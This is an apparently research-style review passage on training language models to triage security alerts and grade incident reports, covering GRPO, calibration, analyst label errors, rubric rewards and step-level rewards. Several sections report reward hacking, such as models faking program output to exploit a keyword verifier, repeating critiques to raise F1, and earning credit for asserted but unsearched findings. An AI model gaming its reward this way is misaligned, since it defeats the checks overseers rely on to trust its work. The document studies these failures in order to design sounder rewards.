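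Khanna and colleagues rejected this prompt because reasoning that recites a threshold is of little use to an analyst, and because rigid rules have exceptions that make confidence harder to estimate. They had the larger model grade each candidate prompt from 0 to 1 on five qualities, including how rigid its thresholds were and how many fields it considered. The search then maximised accuracy multiplied by the lowest of the five grades. A prompt with 87.5% accuracy and a lowest grade of 0.5 scores 0.44, while one with 72% accuracy and a lowest grade of 0.9 scores 0.65. The selected prompt instructed the model not to let any single field decide the outcome, and its accuracy was 72.0%.

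After the later training, the model reached 87.7% on a sample of 512 validation detections, about the same as the rejected prompt had achieved with a few numeric rules. Those rules may reflect real differences between attacks and harmless activity, or the analysts may have been applying similar rules to the same fields. Agreement with the verdicts does not show which. The researchers do not report how the rejected prompt did in the test week, which would have shown whether its rules still worked then.

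### From 66.1% to 82.6%

For self-training, the model wrote reasoning about training detections, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the analyst's verdict. Where it failed, they showed it the verdict and had it write supporting reasoning, much as in MinervaRL, and a judge model filtered the results. If the analyst was wrong, this step teaches the model a persuasive argument for the wrong conclusion.

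Self-training also gave GRPO more to learn from. The share of 2,048 validation detections on which all eight attempts failed fell from 39.5% to 5.4%. GRPO then ran for 8,000 steps, about one pass through the training data, with 48 detections per step and 16 attempts at each.

The researchers asked SOC analysts what they would need before they let software act on a verdict. The analysts would accept automatic closing if 98% of the closed detections were benign, and automatic prioritising if 99% of the prioritised ones were malicious. The researchers set confidence thresholds that met these targets on the validation data, then applied them to the test week:

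| Version | Accuracy | Benign detections closed | Malicious detections prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded prompt | 66.1% | 39.2% | 42.4% |
| With self-training | 76.0% | 52.2% | 44.1% |
| With GRPO, no self-training | 81.7% | 61.6% | 44.8% |
| With self-training and GRPO | 82.6% | 64.8% | 53.0% |

GRPO produced most of the improvement, although self-training clearly helped with malicious detections. But supervised training may have produced an equally accurate model. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of Nemotron to give a label without reasoning. At its loosest threshold, this simpler model correctly identified 75.6% of the benign detections and 88.6% of the malicious ones. Other results in the paper imply that about 40% of the detections were benign, which would make the simpler model's overall accuracy at least 83%. Any advantage of the full system therefore lies in its written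 reasoning and its estimates of which verdicts to trust.

### A second model for confidence

When a model answers immediately, the probability it gives the label reflects its uncertainty. If it gives "benign" a probability of 0.6, an analyst should probably look at the detection. A model that reasons first may write that the evidence points to a harmless program, so the answer is benign. The label then repeats a conclusion already in the text, so "benign" has a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

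Khanna and colleagues trained another copy of Nemotron to read the detection, the reasoning and the label, and to answer "correct" or "incorrect". To train this calibrator, they marked four attempts at each training detection against the analysts' verdicts. The confidence score comes from the relative probabilities the calibrator gives the two answers. If it gives "correct" three times the probability of "incorrect", the model's verdict has a confidence of 0.75.

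An untrained copy did not work as a calibrator. Its scores clustered around 0.73, so no threshold could pick out a group of benign verdicts that was 98% correct, and the system could not close anything automatically. But the trained calibrator also learned from analysts' verdicts, so a high score means that an analyst would probably agree with the verdict, and is not independent evidence that the verdict is true.

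### Precision in the test week

At the strictest thresholds, the full system closed 64.8% of benign detections, compared with 21.8% for the simpler model. But the precision of its closures fell from 98.0% on the validation data to 90.8% in the test week, so about one in 11 closed detections was malicious, up from one in 50. If 40% of the week's detections were benign, the system would have closed roughly 1,100 malicious ones.

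This also makes the comparison with the simpler model less impressive. The simpler model's precision at its strict threshold was still 98.3%. At a looser threshold it closed 75.6% of benign detections at 89.2% precision, so at around 90% precision it closed more than the full system did. The result is stronger for malicious detections, of which the full system prioritised 53.0% at 98.9% precision, compared with the simpler model's 34.7% at 98.3%.

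The guarded prompt's accuracy also fell from 72.0% on the validation data to 66.1% on the test data, before the researchers had trained any parameters. The test week was probably different, and thresholds set on the previous two weeks no longer fitted. Khanna and colleagues recommend continued monitoring and regular recalibration.

They also tested general-purpose models, which had seen none of the SOC's verdicts, on 1,000 of the test detections. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 66.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 64.6% and Nemotron without training on 65.8%. The comparison includes no models from after early 2026, so it is weak evidence about the models available at the end of the year. Opus recognised 97.2% of the benign detections but only 47.0% of the malicious ones, perhaps partly because CrowdStrike's definition of malicious includes "unwanted" actions as well as attacks.

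### What a verdict records

An accuracy of 82.6% means the model agreed with the analysts on 82.6% of detections. Khanna and colleagues don't estimate how often the analysts were wrong. They say a review takes about an hour per detection, but at that rate the training labels alone would have taken about 1,200 people eight weeks of full-time work, so the analysts probably reached many of their verdicts much faster. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical limit of one to five minutes per alert.

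A verdict also reflects an organisation's policy. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working SOC that drafted a verdict for each case. In seven cases the assistant drafted a verdict of malicious and the analyst closed the case as benign, but the assistant was clearly wrong in only one of them. In some of the others, a security control had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts saw nothing left to do. The SOC that Moosmann and colleagues studied used the opposite convention. One of its six test cases was a blocked connection to an attacker's server, and the answer key listed it as a true alarm. A model trained on one SOC's verdicts would lose reward at the other for the same judgement.

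Labels can also go out of date. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used a large company's verdicts, which they say reflect its tolerance of risk, not a universal truth. For example, once the company blocks a dangerous address at the edge of its network, analysts can start dismissing alerts about that address. Chen and colleagues' method rewrites a model's triage instructions until the model misses no threats in a sample of past alerts. On later alerts, the model still missed no threats in three of four scenarios, but it caught only 80.7% of them in the fourth.

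### How often analysts agree

Moosmann and colleagues published each analyst's verdict on each case, so readers can count how often two analysts agreed. Among all pairs who answered the same case, 77% gave the same verdict. Every pair agreed on a routine vulnerability scan, but only 59% agreed on the blocked connection. The researchers chose the six cases for variety, so agreement across a normal day's alerts could be quite different.

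Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends for two raters, corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The formula gives about 0.50 for all the pairs in Moosmann and colleagues' data. Kappa falls when one verdict is much more common than the other, as in most security data. Suppose two analysts each mark two of 100 alerts as attacks, but only one alert is on both lists. They agree on 98 alerts, but chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is only 0.49. The 98% obscures their agreement on only one of the three alerts that either marked as an attack, though the low kappa doesn't mean they were careless. A study should report both raw agreement and kappa.

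Disagreement between analysts shows that some verdicts are wrong, but analysts can also agree on a wrong verdict. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) gave ten junior analysts at a Dutch SOC a mix of real alerts and 22 alerts from recorded malware attacks. Analysts who followed their usual habits dismissed 34% of the attack alerts, but wrongly escalated only 5% of the harmless alerts with a known answer. One analyst dismissed an attack because the connection contained fewer than 50 packets, a limit the SOC used for a different kind of attack. Two others dismissed an alert because alerts based on the same technique had usually been false alarms. Five analysts who followed a structured process, which included checking for related alerts, dismissed 11% of the attack alerts.

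### One wrong label in ten

Suppose a training set has 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are attacks, and 100 of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 20 attacks have the label "harmless" and 80 harmless alerts have the label "attack". Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, measure how much of the learning signal remains:

**J = 1 − share of wrong answers rewarded − share of right answers rejected**

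With only two possible verdicts, a wrong label both rejects the right answer and rewards the wrong one. If 10% of labels are wrong, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1, or 0.8. A right verdict then receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours the right one. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model learns when J is above zero and gets worse when it is below.

This holds only on average. If six of eight attempts correctly call an alert an attack but the alert is labelled "harmless", GRPO gives the six correct attempts an advantage of −0.58 and the two wrong ones +1.73. The update makes the wrong verdict more likely, and only similar alerts with correct labels can reverse it.

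Now suppose the 100 wrong labels have a common cause. Half of the attacks involve very short connections, and analysts dismiss all of these attacks but label everything else correctly. The error rate is still 10% and the average J is still 0.8. But for attacks with short connections J is −1, because the reward always goes to the wrong verdict.

| Average reward | Random errors | Shared blind spot |
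|---|---|---|
| Model that is always right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Model that dismisses the 100 short-connection attacks | 0.82 | 1.00 |

A model loses reward for dismissing these attacks if the analysts' errors are random, but if the analysts share the blind spot, it earns the maximum reward while missing half of all attacks. It would also appear 100% accurate on test data labelled by the same analysts.

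Label errors also make CrowdStrike's result hard to interpret. If 10% of the test labels were wrong at random, a measured accuracy of 82.6% would mean the model's true accuracy was about 91%. If the model had learned the analysts' mistakes, its true accuracy could be lower than 82.6%.

### Experiments with faulty rewards

Experiments outside security support the distinction. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write code. With error rates of up to 20%, its average result stayed within one percentage point of the result without added errors, although the true loss could be larger given the uncertainty in the results. Tolerance of errors varies between models. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, one model learned mathematics almost as well with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, while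 another collapsed at 30%.

Errors with a pattern can be much worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the models learned to write pretend program output with arbitrary numbers, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the damage. A triage model could learn an even simpler pattern, because answering "harmless" earns the reward on every alert in the analysts' blind spot.

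Wrong labels may also be more dangerous in triage than some results from mathematics suggest. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) separates wrong labels that the model's attempts can match from those they cannot. If the stored answer to a maths problem is wrong, the model may never produce that answer, so no attempt earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. Triage has only two verdicts, so every mistaken attempt on a mislabelled alert matches the label, and training reinforces the mistake.

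Developers can adjust the training algorithm for random errors if they know how common these are. But when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, this correction failed even with the true error rates, and Gupta and Joshi report that only rechecking the labels worked. Nearly all the training studies they cover used models from the Qwen family, most used mathematics, and none trained on SOC verdicts.

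### Second reviews and later evidence

A SOC can estimate its error rate by having a second analyst review a random sample without seeing the first verdict. Reviewing 1,000 detections at an hour each takes one person a little over half a year. If each analyst is independently wrong on 10% of detections, they will disagree on 18% and both be wrong on only 1%. A senior analyst can then settle the disagreements, which removes most random errors. But analysts with the same blind spot will agree on the wrong verdict, so the case never reaches the senior analyst.

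Adjudication can also show that two analysts understood the question differently. For the blocked connection, one may have judged whether the activity was malicious and the other whether anyone needed to act. A developer who stored the answers to these two questions as separate labels could reward the correct answer to each.

Later evidence is the best way to correct a shared blind spot. When a team discovers an intrusion, it can trace the attacker's earlier activity and relabel alerts that analysts had dismissed. This can take many weeks, as it did at the supercomputing centre, whereas only two weeks separated CrowdStrike's training and test data. If the team never discovers the intrusion, the wrong labels remain. Even a correct revised label can be unfair as a reward if the evidence was not available when the alert arrived. Developers should therefore keep both the original and revised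 verdicts, with their dates. They should also either give the model only the records that existed when the alert arrived or reward it for asking for more.

Sometimes the evidence contradicts a label without proving it wrong. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026), which concerns records of computer memory, proposes flagging such "benign" labels, recording the conflicting evidence and excluding the examples from strict training. This avoids training a model on doubtful answers, but it may also remove the hardest cases.

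Developers can also look for blind spots directly by adding recorded attacks to the normal queue, as Kersten and colleagues did, and seeing which ones analysts dismiss. They can also review closed alerts that a method without access to the verdicts flags as unusual. Ghifiardi and Rachman compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning on analyst-labelled alerts with two anomaly detectors and found that the methods prioritised largely different groups of alerts.

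These checks matter more once a model closes alerts by itself, because analysts no longer judge those alerts. Chen and colleagues propose that analysts regularly review a sample of the closed alerts and that a single missed threat should trigger an update from recent verdicts. Without such a sample, the next training set would either leave out the closed alerts or label them with the model's own verdicts.

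## How can written findings and reports be graded?

The report on the phishing incident is several paragraphs of prose, so a program can't grade it by comparing it with a stored answer. Researchers instead write a rubric of yes-or-no checks. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's work) answers each check, and a formula combines the answers into one reward.

### Two reports on the phishing incident

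The usual formula is a weighted sum, in which each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

**reward = sum of (weight × answer) / sum of all weights**

Suppose two models write up the phishing incident. The first report is short. It explains the false page and the request to change the bank details, lists the ten stolen accounts, and recommends resetting the passwords and stopping the payment. It gives no times and doesn't mention that the attacker may still be signed in. The second report is four pages long and has a full timeline and a complete list of actions. But it states confidently that the attacker took over only the clerk's account, and it blames a named criminal group without evidence from the logs.

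| Check | Weight | Short report | Long report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a phishing email led staff to type passwords into a false page | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Says that someone used the clerk's account to request new bank details | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the times of the email, the strange login and the request | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists the ten stolen accounts and no others | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends resetting passwords | 2 | 1 | 1 |
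| Recommends ending open sessions | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends stopping the payment | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes no claim that the logs fail to support | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The short report scores 18/22, or 0.82, and the long one 14/22, or 0.64. Under the last check, a report with any unsupported claim loses four points. Without that check, both would score 14/18, or 0.78.

The long report's score of 0.64 is still too high, since a manager who followed it would leave the attacker in control of nine stolen accounts. The report passes the checks on passwords and sessions only because they don't specify which accounts must be covered. If both checks required all ten, its score would fall to 10/22, or 0.45, and the short report's would stay the same. GRPO could still reinforce the long report if the other attempts in its group scored lower. A stricter rule, under which a report must pass every check, would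 give both reports 0, and the model could not learn which is better.

### Rubrics as training rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on rubric scores for medical and science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, usually of seven or eight checks. Essential checks had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and checks for pitfalls 0.9. Qwen made 16 attempts at each question, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the model.

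They compared this weighted sum with a looser method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. The looser method worked best. A model trained with it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors, than a model trained on the judge's marks without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it scored 7% higher. Both figures are relative improvements, not percentage points.

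A smaller experiment trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other conversations. It shows where the useful information came from:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
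| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model could write a rubric about as useful as one written by a person, but only when it started from a good answer. For a security report, that answer would be a trusted account of the incident, which a developer has for a staged attack but often not for a real one. In another test, removing the pitfall checks made no difference (37.2% with or without them). Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor pitfall checks because they have to anticipate what will go wrong. The penalty that separated the two phishing reports may therefore be the hardest kind of check to automate.

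Later work supports the method but gives reasons for caution. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model trained on automatically refined rubrics scored higher on 500 held-out HealthBench questions than one trained on rubrics from the strongest competing method. *Rubricon* used the same judge model for training and testing, as Gunjal and colleagues did for HealthBench, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge. *Autorubric* (2026) reported a smaller gain, from 0.756 to 0.795, measured on the same questions the researchers used to choose the best version of the model.

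*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such judges are by comparing them with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical checks and 76% of science checks, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. The paper also examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge had given credit that the whole panel rejected. In 36% of them, the check had several parts and the answer met only some. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had not stated, and in the rest it accepted a loosely related point. The phishing rubric avoids the first kind of error by checking passwords and sessions separately.

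### What practitioners look for

The five studies of grading in security described below show how closely such scores match people's judgements, but none of them trained a model on its scores.

Okada and colleagues drew their checklist for SOC reports from 13 public guidelines and interviews with practitioners. They took topics such as root cause and impact from the guidelines, and used the interviews to learn what makes a report's treatment of those topics useful. One analyst complained that reports often just list the addresses that communicated, so the reader has to find out what those machines are for. Others wanted a comparison with past behaviour, the effect on the business, and a clear statement of where the SOC's responsibility ends. A practitioner who reviewed the draft checklist objected that prescribing concrete response actions was not the SOC's role, so the researchers softened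 those items.

The researchers then tested whether models could apply the checklist. In the simple method, a model reads the report and marks each item from 1 to 5. Their own system, MESSALA, also has the model break each item into points to check in that report, then combines the two assessments. The test used 40 real reports and ten that a model had written, with 755 marked items in total. Five practitioners took part in the human marking, but two of the researchers marked 30 of the 50 reports.

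The table gives the rank correlation with the human marks, which is 1 if the model ranks the items in the same order as people and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It also gives the typical error (root mean square error) in points.

| Judge | Correlation, simple | Correlation, MESSALA | Error, simple | Error, MESSALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
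| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

For the two GPT-4.1 models, MESSALA barely changed the ranking but reduced the error by more than a quarter, largely because the simple method marks too generously. Correcting this matters to a manager who reads the marks, but it matters less for GRPO, which subtracts the group's average and so cancels any generosity that applies equally to every attempt. Training depends on ranking several reports about the same incident correctly, which the study did not test.

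MESSALA was better at finding specific faults. The researchers damaged 44 good reports, for example by deleting the reasoning that linked the evidence to the conclusion. MESSALA's comments identified the fault at least partly in 38 of them, compared with 31 for the simple method, and clearly in 29, compared with 16.

However, the judge saw only the report, not the logs behind it, so it could detect that a conclusion lacked support in the text but not that a well-explained conclusion was false. The long phishing report might therefore score well. All 40 real reports also concluded that the alert was benign, so the results provide little evidence about reports on successful attacks.

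### Unnecessary checks

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave the judge the facts as well. They invented 12 cloud environments, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security weaknesses, and collected correct and flawed reports on each. In one environment, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files. A flawed report might miss a weakness, invent one, place it on the wrong system or exaggerate its effect. A report had to satisfy every check to pass.

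With six hand-written checks per environment, the judge passed 23 of 24 correct reports and rejected all 48 flawed ones. With 12 model-written checks, it also rejected every flawed report but passed only one of the 24 correct ones. The results changed by only a few percentage points across three Claude models used as judges. Models from other companies might differ more.

The model-written checks failed correct reports because they required things the task did not. An earlier model-written draft for the payroll environment required a report to recommend closing public access to the folder, mention the lack of protection against accidental deletion, and note that logging was off on a second, unrelated account. The practitioner had also objected to the inclusion of advice on fixing problems in Okada and colleagues' checklist. In both cases, people identified things a report does not need to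 contain.

The comparison gives the hand-written checks an advantage, because one of the researchers wrote them for the same planted weaknesses that determined which reports were correct. A later experiment on a larger set of 108 reports is more convincing. The model-written draft rubric passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. The researchers then gave the same model 36 reports from four environments, each marked only "pass" or "fail", and asked it to revise the rubric once. The revised rubric passed about 83% of correct reports overall and 75% in the eight environments that had supplied no examples, and it rejected all the flawed ones.

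The rubric got worse when a model reviewed it without such examples. After four rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, the share of correct reports that passed the hand-written rubric fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another, mostly because Opus had added requirements for repair advice. When Opus reviewed the rubric that had been trained on the examples, it deleted a check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, calling the check "vague" in one of its notes. That check had caught every report that omitted a weakness the rubric's author had not anticipated. Without it, the rubric caught at most a quarter of those reports.

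The hand-written rubric caught none of these unexpected omissions. Experts know better than a model what a report needs, but they can write specific checks only for problems they have thought of. An open-ended check for other weaknesses covers the rest only if the judge has a complete inventory, which a real investigator would not have.

How the checks are combined also affects the grade. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct reports will pass all ten. Allowing a report to fail one check raised the share of correct reports that passed the model-written draft from 5.6% to 69.4%. A weighted sum is more lenient still, but in training the model would get a higher reward for adding the unnecessary advice to every report, so it would learn to write longer reports.

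### Facts are easier to grade than quality

*Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (Kafle, Vykopal and Švábenský, 2027) uses reports on an incident much like the one in the running example. In a classroom exercise, 35 teams of three students responded to a phishing attack on a fictional university. Each team wrote a summary for managers and a warning for users. The summary earned one point for stating each of four things: which reports had alerted the team, that the affected users had been contacted and given new passwords, that the false site had been closed, and that a warning had been issued.

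Four small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, graded the summaries and warnings on ordinary computers. The best model matched the instructors' grades on 97% of summaries when judging whether the team had closed the false site, and on 94% of warnings when judging whether they gave the phishing email's sender address. The models matched the instructors only 69–71% of the time when judging whether a summary covered the original incident reports.

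The models agreed least with the instructors on whether a warning had all the important sections with meaningful content. The best model matched the instructors on 54% of warnings and the worst on 29%. Since this check had three possible marks, random guessing would match about a third of the time. The percentages for the other checks are also hard to interpret, because the study does not report how many teams earned each point. If most teams earned a point, a grader that always awarded it would also match the instructors often.

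A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the problem. It matched the instructors on 46% to 89% of summaries, depending on the item, although it agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 92% of checks. Agreement with other models on medical questions is therefore weak evidence of agreement with people on incident reports.

### Can a judge grade work it could not do?

*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) grades the full record of a model's actions during a penetration test, an authorised attack that tests a network's defences. Its rubric is a tree that divides the overall goal into smaller and smaller requirements until each has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the model avoided a certain machine. The judge assesses these yes-or-no requirements one at a time and can search the record. Each requirement higher in the tree is then scored as the weighted average of those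 directly below it, which gives a single score for the overall goal.

Structuring a rubric as a tree prevents a topic from gaining weight just because it has many checks. In the phishing rubric, recommended actions account for 6 of 22 points because there are three of them, and adding a fourth would increase their share. If the actions formed one branch, its weight would stay the same however many checks it contained.

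Human experts graded the same requirements, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with them on 85%. It also had the best F1, 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much cheaper model, reached 0.72 at $0.16 per record, even though GPT-4.1, a stronger model, had carried out the test. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that checking this work may be easier than doing it. But Flash-Lite scored only 0.06 on the requirements about staying unnoticed, a serious weakness that can't be seen in its average. The comparison covers only three records.

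The judges' mistakes are relevant to grading incident reports. Some weaker judges checked only a few of more than 100 actions before concluding that a forbidden one had never happened. A judge checking a report for unsupported claims has a similar problem, because it may have to search all the logs to establish that evidence is missing. Claude Sonnet 4 applied a rule against repeating scans and failed the model for scanning too little, which the rule did not mention. More precise wording fixed such errors. The researchers also say that similarly skilled experts never disagreed on these requirements, whereas Okada and colleagues' two raters often disagreed. Whether a model touched a particular machine is a much narrower question than whether a report explains its conclusion well enough.

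An answer key helps a judge even more than precise wording does. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models investigate ten compromised cloud machines and write reports with repair plans. Security experts had written 280 checkpoints describing what there was to find. For each checkpoint, a report could earn three points for detection (finding the problem, giving enough evidence and tracing the cause) and two for planning (a correct fix and a complete one). The researchers designed 60–70% of the attackers' actions to leave traces without setting off an alert, and the checkpoints cover these actions too, unlike the alert-based questions in ExCyTIn-Bench.

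Three models judged the reports, and their marks were averaged. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 54.8% on detection and 31.5% on planning when it did the task itself. It could still recognise when another model's report had identified a hidden scheduled task, because a checkpoint specified what to look for. If a report describes an intrusion that the experts missed, no checkpoint covers it, and the judge must be able to investigate the claim itself.

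### Is a rubric score a verifiable reward?

Gunjal and colleagues treat RLVR as a special case of their method, in which the rubric has a single check and a program answers it. One argument for calling rubric rewards "verifiable" too is that many checks have a right answer. For example, ten accounts were stolen in the phishing incident, and a report either lists them or does not. Anyone can also read the rubric, dispute a check and see which checks a report failed, which is impossible with a learned preference score.

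*Autorubric*, by contrast, describes rubric rewards as "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable". Two judges can give the same report different scores, and a model in training may learn to satisfy the judge instead of meeting the rubric's criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also notes that these rewards depend on the judge's quality, although its title claims that training tolerates erroneous rewards.

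A more serious problem is that a rubric can be applied correctly and still reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with the stronger of their two judges, then had their panel compare its answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had become more complete by about one point, but less accurate by 0.85 and less concise by 2.9. In the rubrics the researchers analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. The long phishing report scores too well for the same reason, although the panel's preferences are not ground truth either.

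The term therefore fits some checks better than others. A developer could require each report to end with a fixed list of accounts, times and recommended actions, and have a program compare the list with the record of a staged attack. This comparison would cover 12 of the 22 points in the phishing rubric. A judge would still have to confirm that the prose matched the list, and the four points for avoiding unsupported claims would require a judge that could search the logs.

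## Can single steps of an investigation be rewarded?

Suppose an analyst runs ten searches on the strange login in the phishing incident and correctly concludes that it is an attack. The search of the door log, which places the clerk at head office, may have been decisive, while five others found nothing useful. A reward for the verdict can't distinguish between these searches, because GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. A process reward scores each search separately. The score could come from continuing the investigation several times from each search and counting the correct verdicts, but eight continuations from each of ten searches would mean 80 more investigations for a single alert.

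### Scoring a question without running it

In *I²C-GRPO*, Zloof and colleagues avoid this cost by scoring the question itself. They trained one model in a team of four. This triage model either asks a question or proposes a verdict. The other three models, which training leaves unchanged, gather the initial evidence, answer questions from recorded network traffic, and review verdicts. The researchers prepared and used the reward in five steps:

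1. GPT-5-mini investigated alerts from DARPA 2000. The researchers cut each record just before each of its decisions, which gave 1,536 starting points.
2. For each starting point, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed what to do next.
3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed the findings that these proposals were looking for, such as "this machine communicated with a compromised one", and merged duplicates.
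4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.7 Code and Qwen3.7-Max each ranked the findings by importance, and the average rank set the final order.
5. During training, Qwen3-4B made eight attempts at the next action from the same starting point, and Gemma 4 31B judged which of the listed findings each attempt targeted.

The paper's "experts", which made the proposals, are language models. The rankers are too, and no human analyst takes part in building the list.

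With K findings on the list, the top one has weight K, the next K − 1, and the last 1. The reward squares these weights:

**reward = sum of squared weights of the targeted findings / sum of all squared weights**

For the strange login, a list of four findings might be:

1. The clerk was at head office at 9:17 (squared weight 16).
2. Someone had typed the clerk's password into a false page (9).
3. The account created a new mailbox rule after the login (4).
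4. The login came from a device the clerk had never used (1).

Question A asks where the clerk was at 9:17 and targets only the top finding. Question B asks for all activity by the clerk's browser, account and devices that morning, and targets the other three.

| Weights | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Linear (4, 3, 2, 1) | 4/10 = 0.40 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
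| Squared (16, 9, 4, 1) | 16/30 = 0.53 | 14/30 = 0.47 |

Only the squared weights favour the question about the most important finding. The model also gets a bonus of 0.2 for asking any investigative question and 0.05 for using the right format.

### Results on recorded traffic

Zloof and colleagues tested the trained model on five sets of alerts, each with one attack for every four harmless alerts. The table gives the F1 score for detecting attacks in two sets from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The triage model is Qwen3-4B in every row except the GPT-5-mini row.

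| Triage model | Flooding attacks | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.236 | 0.175 |
| Bonuses only, no reward for findings | 0.308 | 0.244 |
| Imitation of the three models' proposals | 0.609 | 0.478 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.701 | 0.594 |
| A judge's overall score for each action | 0.734 | 0.622 |
| Squared weights, order reversed | 0.749 | 0.615 |
| Equal weights | 0.810 | 0.675 |
| Squared weights | 0.869 | 0.731 |

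The flooding set has 400 attacks and 1,600 harmless alerts. The fully trained model detected about 345 of the attacks and raised 50 false alarms, while GPT-5-mini detected 304 and raised 164. When trained without the reward for findings, the model made more queries but scored 0.308, which is lower than the 0.333 that a program would have scored by escalating every alert.

Most of the improvement seems to come from having a list of sensible findings, since even the reversed list beat GPT-5-mini on both sets. Ranking the findings adds less. Squared weights beat equal weights by 3.1 to 5.8 percentage points on all five sets, but with only three training runs, the advantage on the flooding set could be close to zero.

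Among the four sets that did not come from DARPA 2000, asking questions helped most on infiltration. When the model had to give a verdict immediately from the same initial evidence, it scored 0.515 and found 43.5% of the attacks. A full investigation raised the score to 0.731 and the share of attacks found to 65.5%. The reviewing model did not check the immediate verdicts, so its review may account for some of the difference.

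GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so beating it is weak evidence of performance against the best models available now. The results are also far from what a SOC needs. If one alert in 1,000 were an attack, precision would fall to about 2.7% at the flooding set's false-alarm rate of 3.15%.

### Credit for unsupported claims

The reward does not depend on whether a verdict is correct. It also credits findings that the model merely asserts, because the judge reads the model's reasoning as well as its question or verdict. In the example, a model that ran no searches, claimed all four findings and declared the login harmless would earn 1 for the findings and 0.05 for the format, a total of 1.05. Question A would earn 0.78 with both bonuses.

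The formula also doesn't penalise extra findings. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes using a similar reward to train a model to critique answers. The reward measured how many of a human reviewer's points the model made, so the model learned to write far too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse. The researchers then tried F1, which penalises extra points, but after long training the model raised its score by repeating identical critiques, so they had to tell the judge to check for repetition.

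Zloof and colleagues acknowledge that unsupported claims can earn credit, and they did not track how many findings the model claimed or how long its reasoning became. The model's good results on new alerts suggest that it did not rely heavily on this loophole, but it went through the training data only once, and longer training might produce a different result.

The bonus for asking questions appeared to help. Without it, investigations on the flooding set were shorter and the false-alarm rate rose from 3.15% to 10.08%. However, the model does not learn from the reward when to stop. In use, an investigation ends only when the reviewing model accepts a verdict, and there is no limit on the number of steps.

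### Repeatability of the matching judge

The reward also depends on a model deciding whether a question targets a finding. To test how consistent these decisions are, Zloof and colleagues had four models match each of 100 saved responses to its list of findings 20 times. They measured agreement between two attempts by dividing the number of findings matched in both by the number matched in at least one.

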